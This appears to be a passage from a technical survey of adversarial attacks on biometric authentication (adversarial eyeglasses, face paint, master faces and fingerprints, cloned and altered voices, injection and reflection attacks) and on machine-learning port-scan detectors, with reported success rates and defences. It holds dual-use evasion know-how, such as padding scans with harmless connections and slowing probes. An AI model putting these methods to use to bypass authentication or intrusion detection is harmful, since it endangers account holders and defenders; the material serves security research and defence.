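Finding one pattern took up to about 4.4 hours on a laptop, and printing the frames cost about $0.22. Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera with a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The researchers took 30 to 50 photos in each session.

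| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The six dodging rates average 96% and the six impersonation rates 68%. The last column includes only impersonations in which the network's confidence exceeded a threshold, set so that the network still accepted about 92% of genuine photos. With that threshold, the impersonation rate averages 54%.

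Success depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. Wearer C could not dodge the ten-person network with the normal frames and needed larger ones, which covered 10% of the image. Sharif and colleagues suggest that this network associated glasses with C, the only person who wore them in its training photos.

They also tried a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service that returned the three most likely names with confidence scores. They trained it to recognise the same ten people, then searched for frame patterns that raised the target's score. All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. These results apply to digital photos, since the researchers did not print the frames, and to a system trained to recognise only ten people.

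Another way to go unrecognised is to stop the detector from finding a face. The researchers altered digital photos to fool the Viola-Jones detector, a chain of simple classifiers that is not a neural network. It missed 19 of 20 altered faces, and all 20 when the researchers added accessories such as a wig, a winter hat and glasses to the photos before altering them.

### Cameras that see in the dark

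Later researchers looked for better places to put the pattern. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) describes eye shadow, fabric masks, medical bandages, stickers on hats and light from a projector. One group 3D-printed a textured surface to wear on the face. In physical tests, it fooled four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems.

Many systems that unlock devices or doors, such as Apple's Face ID and Microsoft's Windows Hello, use near-infrared cameras, which work in the dark. Near-infrared images vary less with the lighting and have one colour channel instead of three, so these systems might be harder to fool. *Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) tested this idea on six neural networks, though not on either of those products. Each network compared a near-infrared photo with a gallery of ordinary photos and chose the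 person with the highest cosine similarity.

The attackers again knew the networks' weights and wore printed frames, this time with grey patterns. Impersonation required a more complex objective than dodging. The program had to raise the similarity to the target and lower the similarity to the wearer, as well as to anyone else in the gallery who was more similar than the target or nearly as similar. In digital tests on one network, this objective had a success rate of 91%, compared with 84% when the program only raised the similarity to the target. Larger galleries made impersonation harder. Against networks of the same design, it succeeded in 98.8% of digital attempts with ten people in the gallery, 95.0% with 100 and 91.0% with about 360.

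In the physical test, three people wore a separate pair of frames for each network and each goal, and the researchers took ten photos of each pair. They reported average success rates of 98.33% for dodging and 77.77% for impersonation. Both averages include one network adversarially trained against patterned patches, so the impersonation figure understates how vulnerable the other five were.

| Networks | Dodging | Impersonation |
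|---|---|---|
| All six | 98.33% | 77.77% |
| The five without the defence | 98.67% | 86.00% |
| The one with the defence | 96.66% | 36.66% |

The defence hardly affected dodging. It seems to have made impersonation much harder, but the evidence is weak because the 36.66% rate comes from only three pairs of wearer and target. One wearer succeeded in all ten photos, another in one and the third in none. Photos of the same person in the same glasses tend to give the same result, so 30 photos provide much less evidence than 30 different people would.

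The frames were much less effective against networks other than the one they were made for. The researchers tested this on four of the networks, three of them variants of a design called LightCNN. When they tried frames made for one variant on another, dodging succeeded 23 to 63% of the time and impersonation 0 to 37%. When they tried frames between these variants and the fourth network, which had a different design, dodging succeeded at most 33% of the time in either direction and impersonation never did. An attacker who cannot identify the network would therefore have some chance of dodging it but little chance of passing as a chosen person.

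### Commercial services and real cameras

In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues attacked a commercial face recognition camera without knowing its inner workings, using patterns they made with three public face networks as surrogates. The attacker held a smartphone displaying the pattern near their mouth. Five volunteers each tried five patterns per attack method, five times each.

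The new attack made the camera misidentify the volunteers in 48% of trials, or 56% with a version that kept the colours smooth. Three earlier attacks, also shown on the phone, succeeded in 24 to 28%. The smooth version did better on the camera even though the researchers had expected smoothing to matter less on a screen than on paper. The camera still recognised people who held up a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, so the phone's presence does not explain the result. Dodging is more useful against a camera looking for particular people than at a locked door, where it only keeps the attacker out.

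Paik and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which an impersonator knows nothing about the enrolled person's face and gets only a few attempts. An attacker who tries random faces succeeds with a probability of roughly the false match rate times the number of attempts. To do better, Paik and colleagues computed "master faces", each of which resembles as many people as possible according to one network. Many companies build their products on a public face-matching service, and an attacker can buy access to the same one. From the scores it returns for pairs of photos, the attacker can work out how its embeddings lie relative to one another, then find the most crowded parts of the embedding space and reconstruct faces that belong there.

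Against Amazon's Rekognition service, master faces succeeded 1.75 to 6.57 times as often as random faces, and the queries needed to prepare them cost about $100. The absolute success rates were low. At a threshold that accepts one stranger in 10,000, 30 master faces succeeded against 0.82% of people in one photo collection, compared with 0.29% for 30 random faces.

The danger is greater if matching anyone in a gallery is enough. If ρ is the chance of passing as one given person and the gallery holds N people, the chance of passing as at least one of them is

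1 − (1 − ρ)^N

For a gallery of 100 people, those rates give about 26% with random faces and 56% with master faces. As a defence, Paik and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the service's scores, which would make the embeddings harder to reconstruct.

These experiments used digital images and did not attack any deployed product. In front of a real camera, an attacker would have to show a print or wear a mask, which presentation attack detection might catch. However, *Ghost Attack* (2026) reports fooling both a face matcher and presentation attack detection with a reflected image.

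*Flux-Guard* (2026) altered photos to resemble another person and submitted them to two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun. It reports high average confidence scores from both, but an average does not show how many photos would have passed a given threshold.

### Real faces, changing light and people who notice

Both eyeglass studies tested three people indoors under controlled conditions. A street camera records people at varying distances, in changing light and from many angles, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that an attack there might have to tolerate much more variation.

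In a larger experiment, an attack worked much less well on real faces than in edited photos. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues looked for stripes and chevrons that anyone could paint on their face to avoid recognition. They first used an image generator to add the patterns to photos. With the best pattern, ten neural networks had an average accuracy of only 26% on these pictures. The researchers then painted three patterns on 20 people and took 1,120 photos, including some without paint. The pattern that had worked best in the edited photos reduced average accuracy from 99.5% to 80.2%, while a random pattern reduced it to 94.9%.

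Accuracy varied widely between networks, falling to 55% and 49% for two versions of FaceNet but staying between 91% and 94% for three networks based on Transformers. The photos were sharp and evenly lit, which made recognition easier than it would often be in public. Several participants reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that the phones' threshold is stricter, which would make dodging easier.

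Attackers also have to consider the people around them, since a guard can notice a face pattern without knowing why it works. Less conspicuous patterns tend to work less well. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) measured mean average precision, a score for how highly a system ranks the right person in a search. When the attacker did not know the network, a conspicuous patch reduced the score from 72% to 0.4%, but a natural-looking one reduced it only to 43%. When the attacker knew the network, the natural-looking patch reduced the score from 90% to 5%, so requiring a natural appearance mainly weakened attacks on unknown networks.

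Sharif and colleagues did not test whether bystanders would notice their eyeglass frames. Wei and colleagues found that even researchers who later designed attacks to be inconspicuous mostly argued that people would not notice them, instead of testing this. Cohen and Sharif recommend that a human supervisor at important checkpoints make sure people are not wearing facial accessories. This would stop the glasses, but it costs money and does not help with unattended cameras or online identity checks.

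### Protecting one's own face

Many people who want to avoid recognition have done nothing wrong. Companies collect photos from the internet to build face search engines, and researchers have developed tools that slightly alter a photo before its owner posts it. Some are designed to stop the altered photo from matching the person.

Published success rates for such tools often exceed 90%, but Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that many evaluations leave out the alignment step. Of the 13 methods they examined, only the earliest aligned the faces during testing. The others mostly resized the whole photo or a rough crop. Alignment resamples the face onto a different grid of pixels, which can weaken a pattern designed for the original grid. When Parlayıcı and colleagues added realistic detection and alignment, the success rate of a standard dodging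 attack fell from 54.8% to 24.3%, while that of their own method fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. On three newer networks that neither attack had used as a surrogate, the standard attack lost 90 to 98% of its protection and their own method lost 20 to 69%.

The researchers avoided most of the loss by including alignment when they computed the pattern, which raised protection by 24 to 58 percentage points on the newer networks and a commercial system.

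They also found that ten of the 13 methods used similarity thresholds that were too lenient. The thresholds should have accepted about 1% of strangers, but on whole photos they accepted 2.3 to 5.4%. This makes impersonation look easier than it is and dodging look harder.

Other tools try to protect people in photos they do not control, such as security camera footage. *Fawkes* (2020) introduced a program that "cloaks" the photos a person posts online. Cloaking is a poisoning attack because a company that collects these photos learns a false representation of the person. In the earlier example, cloaking would move Ana's stored embedding away from (1, 0, 0), so an ordinary photo of her would no longer be close enough to match.

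Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, object that the user has to choose a cloak first and cannot change it once someone has copied the photo. The company can then wait for a better network or train one to ignore the cloak. They tested both strategies on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities, against two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey.

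An ordinary network misidentified cloaked users 55 to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users. The researchers then ran the cloaking programs on photos of other people and trained the network to give the cloaked and original photos similar embeddings. After this, it recognised cloaked users as accurately as unprotected ones. A company needs no inside knowledge to train its network this way, since anyone can use the cloaking programs.

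Waiting for a better face recognition network also defeated the cloaks. The 2021 version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the network it was designed to fool, but failed against MagFace, a network published a month before that version. LowKey fooled MagFace, but failed against a version of OpenAI's CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. Switching to a better cloak did not protect users who had already posted photos with an older one. When half of a person's photos had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, the error rate on the network that the new version targeted was only 6%. Even one uncloaked photo online could greatly reduce the protection.

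Newer tools are designed with the company's response in mind. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) trains its cloak against a program that tries to restore the original photo, which makes the cloak more resistant to the restoration methods tested. The objection still applies, because nobody can train a cloak against a method that does not exist yet.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that glasses and face paint put the wearer in a better position. The operator has to choose a network before the person walks past the camera, so the person can adapt the disguise to it. But if the operator keeps the footage, a later network may still recognise the face in it.

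## Voices, fingerprints and the detectors of fakes

A face or voice matcher measures how closely a sample resembles a stored one, not where the sample came from. A good copy of someone's voice should therefore get a high score, and a more accurate matcher may accept more copies. In *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, Kassis and Hengartner (2021) found that a neural speaker verifier let through more fake voices than an older statistical one. They suggested that this was because the neural verifier was better at recognising voices.

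Designers therefore put a second classifier beside the matcher to judge whether the sample is live and genuine. They call it presentation attack detection for faces and fingerprints, and a spoofing countermeasure for voices. In the simplest arrangement, the system accepts a sample x from someone who claims to be person u only if

matcher(x, u) = match and countermeasure(x) = genuine

Most voice systems still pair a speaker verifier with a separate countermeasure, according to *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, 2026).

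The attacker has to get the same sample past both the speaker verifier and the countermeasure that detects fakes, and a change that helps with one can hurt with the other. Hiding the traces of a speech synthesiser, for example, may also make the voice less recognisable. In Kassis and Hengartner's tests, 72% of fake voices passed the verifier alone, but only 1.5 to 3.9% passed both the verifier and a countermeasure. If the two classifiers had erred independently, 3.1 to 5.8% would have passed both, so a fake that passed one was less likely than average to pass the other.

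### Adversarial changes to a fake voice

An attacker can make a fake voice with text-to-speech software or with voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, tested whether small further changes to fake audio could defeat the countermeasures meant to detect it. They attacked three neural networks whose weights they knew, using the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version.

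The networks read a spectrogram, which records how much energy a sound has at each frequency and moment. The researchers reported the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a countermeasure accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. The table gives the results for the largest changes they tried.

| Countermeasure | No attack | One gradient step | Iterated attack |
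|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN-big | 3.9% | 48.5% | 93.1% |
| LCNN-small | 6.2% | 48.4% | 89.8% |
| SENet12 | 6.1% | 51.6% | 87.2% |

A rate of 50% is no better than guessing, and a rate of 93% means that the countermeasure almost always ranks fakes as more genuine than real recordings. Five listeners could not tell the altered recordings from the originals and answered correctly 48.4% of the time.

Changes computed on one network also raised the error rates of the other two. The changes transferred best from the large network to the small one with a similar design. But all three networks were trained on the same data, which makes transfer easier, and the test included no speaker verifier.

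Kassis and Hengartner argued that such attacks would mostly fail in practice. A server receives sound, so the attacker has to turn the altered spectrogram back into sound. The countermeasures use the strength of each frequency but not its phase (its position within a cycle). The attack changes the strengths but reuses the old phases, and the mismatch creates artefacts of the kind countermeasures look for.

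When Kassis and Hengartner fed altered spectrograms directly into three networks, the attack always succeeded. After the spectrograms were converted to sound, the success rate stayed near 100% for one network but fell to 59% and 50% for the others. Against networks whose weights the attacker did not know, the best rate was 10.5%, compared with 8.1% for unaltered fakes. Kassis and Hengartner suggested that earlier researchers had reported high success rates because they skipped the conversion, but Liu and colleagues describe carrying it out, so this does not explain their results.

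The solution was to compute changes to the sound itself. If g turns a sound x into features and L is the loss of a surrogate network, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂g · ∂g/∂x

This shows how each point of the waveform affects the loss, and the attacker never has to rebuild the sound from a spectrogram. To deal with both classifiers at once, the attack keeps every change below a fixed limit and minimises

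λ₁ · L(verifier)(x, y) + λ₂ · L(countermeasure)(x)

where y is a genuine recording of the victim, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The first term keeps the voice close to the victim's and the second removes signs of a machine.

Kassis and Hengartner tested this on 20,000 fakes. The target system combined a non-neural statistical verifier with one of three neural countermeasures. The attacker's surrogate countermeasure always differed from the target's in design and training data. The table shows the share of fakes that passed both classifiers.

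| Target countermeasure | Unaltered fakes | Best attack on this target | Settings that worked best on SENet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN, full version | 1.5% | 34.1% | 1.1% |
| LCNN, half version | 3.9% | 73.5% | 28.1% |
| SENet | 3.6% | 93.6% | 93.6% |

The highest rate, 93.6%, came from an attack that used only the verifier's loss, but the same settings failed almost completely against the full LCNN. Larger changes did not always help. The best attack on the full LCNN fell from 34.1% to 4.6% when the researchers allowed changes seven times as large, probably because the changes became too specific to the surrogate. The researchers found the best settings by testing many combinations, which an attacker with only a few attempts at an unknown system could not do.

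### Six attempts at a voice check

Two years later, Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, presented an attack that needed no surrogate countermeasure. They reasoned that all countermeasures depend on some of the same clues, such as the sound of the pauses between words and how a recording's energy is spread across frequencies. Ordinary sound processing can alter these clues without damaging the voice too much. The attack takes about four seconds per recording and needs no prior queries to the target.

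The researchers assumed a strict system that asks the caller to repeat a random phrase, so that an old recording of the victim is useless. Speech-to-text software then checks the words, so the attacker has a third test to pass. They tried the attack on 14 neural countermeasures and five speaker verifiers, including Amazon's Voice ID. They listened to several thousand fakes and chose 474 good ones, which imitated 48 people. The countermeasures alone accepted 1.9 to 4.0% of the original fakes, and 11.6 to 65.8% after the changes.

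To estimate success against a whole system, Kassis and Hengartner measured the share p of altered fakes that passed both the verifier and the countermeasure. They multiplied it by 0.86, the average share of 25 recordings that two speech-to-text services transcribed the same way before and after the changes. The estimated chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − 0.86p)ⁿ

The table gives the results for four of the combinations. The single-attempt figures follow from the formula.

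| Countermeasure and verifier | Altered, one attempt | Altered, three attempts | Altered, six attempts | Unaltered, six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG and a neural verifier | 56.6% | 91.8% | 99.3% | 10.8% |
| WAV2VEC and the same verifier | 8.9% | 24.4% | 42.8% | 10.8% |
| WAV2VEC and Voice ID | 3.0% | 8.6% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| LCNN and Voice ID | 1.7% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 3.8% |

These are the highest and lowest results for altered fakes, plus two combinations with WAV2VEC, the countermeasure that accepted the fewest fakes. The widely quoted 99% success rate after six attempts therefore applies to the weakest combination, and it assumes that the attempts are independent. If a fake fails because the cloning software imitates that victim badly, the next one will probably fail too. In the extreme case where all six attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of success against the weakest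 combination would stay at 56.6%.

Voice ID had no countermeasure at the time, so the researchers paired it with public ones. None of the results come from a complete commercial product. On its own, Voice ID accepted 69% of the unaltered fakes and 65% of the altered ones. Amazon added a countermeasure after the researchers reported their findings. It later announced that it would end support for the service on May 20, 2026, according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*.

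Phone lines remove high frequencies and compress the sound, which weakened the attack. When the researchers sent the altered fakes through real phone calls, WAV2VEC accepted 6.0% of them, compared with 1.5% of the unaltered ones. The other seven countermeasures that worked on phone recordings accepted 22 to 57% of the altered fakes.

The changes also made the fakes easier for people to notice. Listeners compared pairs of recordings and said whether the same person was speaking in both. They answered "different" for 18% of pairs of genuine recordings from one person, 30% of pairs with an unaltered fake and 50% of pairs with an altered one. Only 20 people took part, but the result suggests that altering a fake to fool the countermeasure makes the voice somewhat less convincing to listeners.

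### Newer cloned voices

Voice-cloning software has improved so much that attackers may no longer need adversarial changes. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. A neural speaker verifier set to accept one stranger in 10,000 accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the clones, depending on the program. The researchers call the verifier commercial in their abstract, but they trained it themselves on a public collection of recordings.

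Hong and colleagues also trained a neural countermeasure on clones from the same three programs. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on new speakers cloned with those programs, but 24.84% on clones from eight systems not used in training. The second figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 326 recordings, 169 of them fake. Background noise raised the error rate to 16.24%, but training on noisy recordings brought it down to 2.55%. Unfamiliar cloning systems are a harder problem than noise, because a defender cannot collect examples from software that does not exist yet. They did not report how many clones would have passed both the verifier and the countermeasure.

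Detectors of fake speech can quickly become outdated. AASIST, a countermeasure trained on fakes from 2019, accepted only 2.3% of the unaltered fakes in Kassis and Hengartner's experiment. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) tested the same public version on clones made with Qwen3-TTS, a recent open program that can copy a voice from a short sample. On speech from meetings, AASIST flagged 13% of the clones made with one of the program's two methods and 1% of those made with the other, but 17% of the genuine recordings, so its alarms were useless for finding these clones.

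The detector's errors depended on the cloning program and the type of recording. AASIST flagged 86 to 91% of clones from an older program, XTTS-v2, although people easily recognised them as fake. On air-traffic radio, it wrongly flagged 99% of the genuine recordings, apparently because they sounded nothing like the studio speech it was trained on. Three listeners chose the clone as real in 27 to 36% of cases when they heard a meeting recording and its Qwen3-TTS clone side by side, a comparison that someone answering a phone usually can't make.

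Newer detectors do much better on public tests. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a developer's report on its own detector, reports detection rates of at least 99.9% for 15 of the 16 types of attack in ASVspoof 5. The test contains 680,774 recordings, many compressed or sent through phones and Bluetooth devices. Two of its attacks use adversarial filters. The detector did worse on one text-to-speech system and on recordings compressed twice. The organisers described the test in 2024, so a high score does not show how well the detector would handle later cloning programs or an attacker who adapts to it.

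### Fingerprints that match many people

An attacker can sometimes fool a fingerprint reader without a copy of the victim's fingerprint. The sensor on a phone is usually too small to capture a whole fingertip, so the phone stores several partial prints and accepts a finger that matches any of them. Partial prints contain less detail than complete ones, and some, which researchers call master prints, happen to match many people.

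As with galleries of faces, even an ordinary print is likely to match someone if the collection is large enough. If a matcher wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000, the chance of at least one false match among 10,000 independent records is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The search returns one false match on average, but 37% of searches return none and some return several. By the same arithmetic, an attacker trying to unlock one phone that stores twelve partial prints and allows five attempts gets 60 comparisons and only about a 0.6% chance of success. Real comparisons are not fully independent, since the stored prints come from the same finger.

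A master print improves these odds, as master faces do in face recognition. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2018) trained a generative adversarial network on real fingerprints to turn a list of numbers into a realistic print. An evolutionary search then varied the numbers and kept those whose prints matched the most people.

When the matcher's threshold accepted one stranger in 100, one synthetic print matched 77% of the people in a set of partial prints. The share fell to 23% when the threshold accepted one stranger in 1,000, and to about 1% at one in 10,000. The matcher compared the points where ridges end or split, so the neural network was the attacker's tool rather than the target. The researchers submitted digital images, not artificial fingers, which would also have to pass presentation attack detection.

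Master prints are more effective when the attacker knows something about the victim. *PrintListener* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) inferred the general pattern of a fingerprint from the sound of the finger sliding across a screen, then generated a master print with that pattern. At a threshold that accepted one stranger in 10,000, the attack matched up to about a quarter of partial prints and 9% of complete ones within five attempts. A strict threshold therefore offers less protection if the attacker can narrow down the victim's print pattern.

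### A reflected face against three checks

Besides the classifiers for matching and presentation attack detection, face recognition systems may use a third to detect morphs, which are photos that blend two people's faces so that both may match the result. *Ghost Attack* tests all three against the same optical illusion. The attack adapts Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage effect in which a reflection appears to float in front of the audience. A reflection of another person's face overlays the attacker's, and the camera records a mixture of the two. The attacker needs no information about the networks.

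The researchers recorded 100 identities and analysed 8,482 video frames with five face matchers, three presentation attack detectors and four morph detectors, all based on neural networks. They used pictures of faces on a laptop screen instead of live people, which made the test easier to repeat but undermined its most important result. The three presentation attack detectors accepted 80 to 96% of frames with a strong reflection, but they also accepted 90 to 95% of frames without one, although those frames showed a face on a screen, which such detectors should reject. For two of the three, adding the reflection lowered the acceptance rate.

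The morph detectors missed 16 to 61% of the attack frames at a threshold meant to flag 3% of genuine faces. The researchers had trained them on ordinary digital morphs, so some difficulty with a reflection was to be expected. But two of the detectors were also weak on digital morphs, with one missing all 100 in a comparison test and the other missing 40.

Results for the face matchers depended on the threshold and on what counted as success.

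| Matcher | Matched the reflected person, 5% threshold | Matched an uninvolved person, 5% threshold | Matched the reflected person, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 0% | 5.5% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 0% | 7.3% |
| VGG-Face | 6.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% |
| ArcFace | 6.7% | 25.3% | 0% |

Each threshold is the share of strangers that the matcher would accept, and the other figures are shares of frames. ArcFace at the 5% threshold wrongly matched 32.75% of frames to someone else, the largest share in the results. Most of those matches were to someone who was neither the attacker nor the person in the reflection, so they would rarely help an impersonator. Both thresholds are also lenient, since even the stricter one accepts 100 times as many strangers as a threshold of one in 10,000.

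A system that accepts a person on the basis of any single frame is easier to fool, because an attacker in front of a camera can supply many frames. At the 1% threshold, the share of videos with at least one wrongly accepted frame ranged from 2% for MagFace to 81% for ArcFace.

*Ghost Attack* reports that the illusion defeats all three kinds of classifier at once, but doesn't say what share of frames passed all three. At the 1% threshold, the matcher accepted 7.3% of frames as the reflected person, so at most 7.3% could have passed all three. The test also didn't include a camera that measures depth directly, which some phones have.

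### Showing a fake and injecting one

In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a mask, a photo or a reflection. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds a fake recording into the software behind it. Kassis and Hengartner assumed injection in both of their studies. To attack a banking app, their attacker uses a modified phone that delivers a sound file in place of the microphone's signal. The attacker does not need the victim's own phone, but may also need the victim's PIN.

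Injection bypasses the camera or microphone, so the attacker controls the input precisely. Sharif and colleagues found that printing and photographing their eyeglass frames changed the colours, but an injected image arrives exactly as the attacker computed it. High success rates on digital images therefore matter more for a system that accepts video from a person's own device than for a camera at a guarded door.

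A presentation attack detector may miss an injected video because the video contains no paper edge, screen glare or mask texture. The software also has to establish whether the video came from a real sensor. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, revised in 2025, call for remote identity checks to include presentation attack detection, controls that make it more likely that the media came from a real sensor, and analysis of the media for signs of forgery.

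Testing standards also treat presentation attacks and injection attacks separately. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks and defines two error rates: the share of attacks that a detector accepts as genuine, and the share of genuine samples that it rejects as attacks. It specifies how to test and report results but sets no pass mark. A good result under this standard is not evidence that a system resists injection attacks. The European standards body CEN published a separate specification for those, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024.

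Phone calls are especially hard to protect because the caller can use any device. An attacker can play a cloned voice into the call from a computer, without a modified phone or a PIN. Some liveness checks use a phone's sensors to detect the physical movements of speech, but landlines lack these sensors. Kassis and Hengartner point out that a bank that accepts calls from landlines cannot depend on these checks, and therefore recommend adding another authentication factor, such as a fingerprint or face.

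## Port-scan detectors and attackers who adapt to them

Someone who scans ports controls the timing and contents of the packets but not the target's replies, and port-scan detectors look at both.

### How a scan becomes features

A single connection in a scan gives a classifier very little information. *immUNITY* (2026), which describes a system for detecting slow and low-volume attacks, analyzes 15 minutes of internet backbone traffic from November 2024. Scans made up 69.1% of the connections but only 15.5% of the packets. Scanning connections contained about one packet on average, compared with about 98 for harmless ones.

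Detectors group connections by source address and summarise each group over a time window. Ring, Landes and Hotho (2018), in *Detection of slow port scans in flow-based network traffic*, count how many targets refused a source's connections, how many never answered, and how many of its connections went to addresses or services that do not exist. Scanners make these failed connections more often than ordinary users because they don't yet know what the network contains.

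Some scans try many ports on one machine, while others try one port on many machines, so detectors usually count distinct ports and distinct addresses separately. They may also measure how evenly a source spreads its connections over ports. *PARD-SSM* (2026), another detection system, uses the entropy

H = −Σ P(p) · log₂ P(p)

where P(p) is the share of connections that go to port p. The entropy is zero if every connection goes to the same port, and log₂ n if the connections are spread evenly over n ports.

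A scanner can add harmless traffic to lower its ratio of failed connections without changing the number of failures. Suppose a source probes 12 closed ports in a minute, so that all 12 connection attempts fail. If it also makes 108 successful connections to a web server on another port during that minute, it still has 12 failures, but its failure ratio drops from 100% to 10%.

| Feature | 12 probes alone | With 108 ordinary connections |
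|---|---|---|
| Distinct ports | 12 | 13 |
| Failed connections | 12 | 12 |
| Share of connections that failed | 100% | 10% |
| Port entropy | 3.6 | 0.8 |

The extra traffic hides the scan from a detector that relies on the failure ratio or the entropy, but it does not reduce the counts.

### What slowing down costs

To reduce the counts, the scanner has to send fewer probes in each window. If it waits d seconds between probes, a window of W seconds contains about W/d probes, and a scan of N ports takes N · d seconds.

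| Time between probes | Time to scan 1,000 ports | Ports probed in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds | 600 |
| 5 seconds | 83 minutes | 12 |
| 15 seconds | 4.2 hours | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 3.5 days | 1 at most |

Ring and colleagues give the last two intervals as examples of what careful attackers use. A patient attacker can wait that long, but the results may be out of date by the end of the scan if machines join or leave the network. The attacker could also divide the ports among several source addresses, which lowers the counts for each address but requires control of more machines.

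A defender can lengthen the window to catch slower scans, but *DeepChronos* notes that longer windows add noise and computation and delay the answer. Ring and colleagues instead keep the window short and count how many times in a row a source has shown any of the warning signs.

Some detectors have no time window. Threshold Random Walk, which Ring and colleagues describe, is a statistical method rather than a neural network, and it updates a score for each source after every connection. Suppose 80% of an ordinary user's connections succeed but only 20% of a scanner's do. A scanner's connection is then four times as likely to fail as an ordinary user's, so each failure multiplies the score by 4 and each success divides it by 4. If the score starts at 1 and the alarm threshold is 100, four failures in a row raise an alarm (4⁴ = 256), whether they take a second or a day. Slowing down does not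 help the scanner unless the detector discards old scores, but the scanner can lower its score by making successful connections.

### Attacks on tables of features

Early attacks on neural intrusion detectors changed features directly, without producing any traffic. Wang (2018), in *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries*, used NSL-KDD, a public table of connection records. The attacker knew the neural network's weights and applied four methods from image research, including the fast gradient sign method and Papernot and colleagues' saliency attack.

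*Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a review of the field, reports that before the adversarial attacks, the network scored a random attack record above a random normal one about 94% of the time. The adversarial attacks reduced its detection accuracy for denial-of-service attacks from 93% to 24%. These accuracy figures do not cover NSL-KDD's separate class for scans and other probes. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* cites a recommendation to evaluate detectors separately for each type of attack, because the way they summarise traffic affects which types they can detect.

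In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020) judged that an attacker could safely change only 29 of the roughly 120 NSL-KDD features. Changing the protocol or the service, for example, would break the connection. They also allowed the 29 features only to increase, since an attacker can add empty packets but may not be able to remove packets.

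According to the review, the saliency attack was judged the most realistic of Wang's four methods because it changes few features, but the attacker may still be unable to control some of them.

*Tiki-Taka* (Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, 2020) tested attacks on three neural detectors under stricter limits. The attacker could change 22 features, mostly related to timing, by at most 20% each, and the altered values had to be consistent, so an average could not exceed the corresponding maximum. The attacker saw only whether the detector classified the traffic as malicious. The best attack succeeded 35.7% of the time. The data covered seven kinds of network attack, but port scans were not a separate class.

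Even consistent features may be hard to produce with real packets. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) argues that success rates measured on feature lists systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve with real traffic, because of the side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues described for malware. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tested neural detectors and found that adversarial changes became less effective once the researchers saved the traffic as packet files and read it back.

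### From possible features to real packets

The attack in *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) produced only feature lists that could come from real connections. It targeted a neural network that detected botnet traffic, which comes from computers under an attacker's remote control. The network's 756 features summarised each minute of traffic on commonly used ports, with values such as the total, smallest and largest number of bytes per connection. The attacker knew the network's weights and could only add connections.

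These features depend on one another. If a computer makes three connections of 200, 400 and 600 bytes, the total is 1,200 and the maximum is 600. One more connection of 1,000 bytes raises the total to 2,200 and the maximum to 1,000. An ordinary gradient attack might change only the total. FENCE changes the feature with the steepest gradient, then updates all the features that depend on it.

The attack evaded the network 99% of the time at the largest change tested, and larger changes needed at most 12 extra connections. Chernikova and Oprea produced realistic connection records but did not send the traffic. Their method would also be less useful to someone scanning ports, because adding connections cannot reduce the number of distinct ports contacted.

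In *Analysis of Neural Network Detectors for Network Attacks*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) generated packets designed to both evade a neural detector and compromise the target. They demonstrated this on two attacks that plant false address information in a network, not on port scans.

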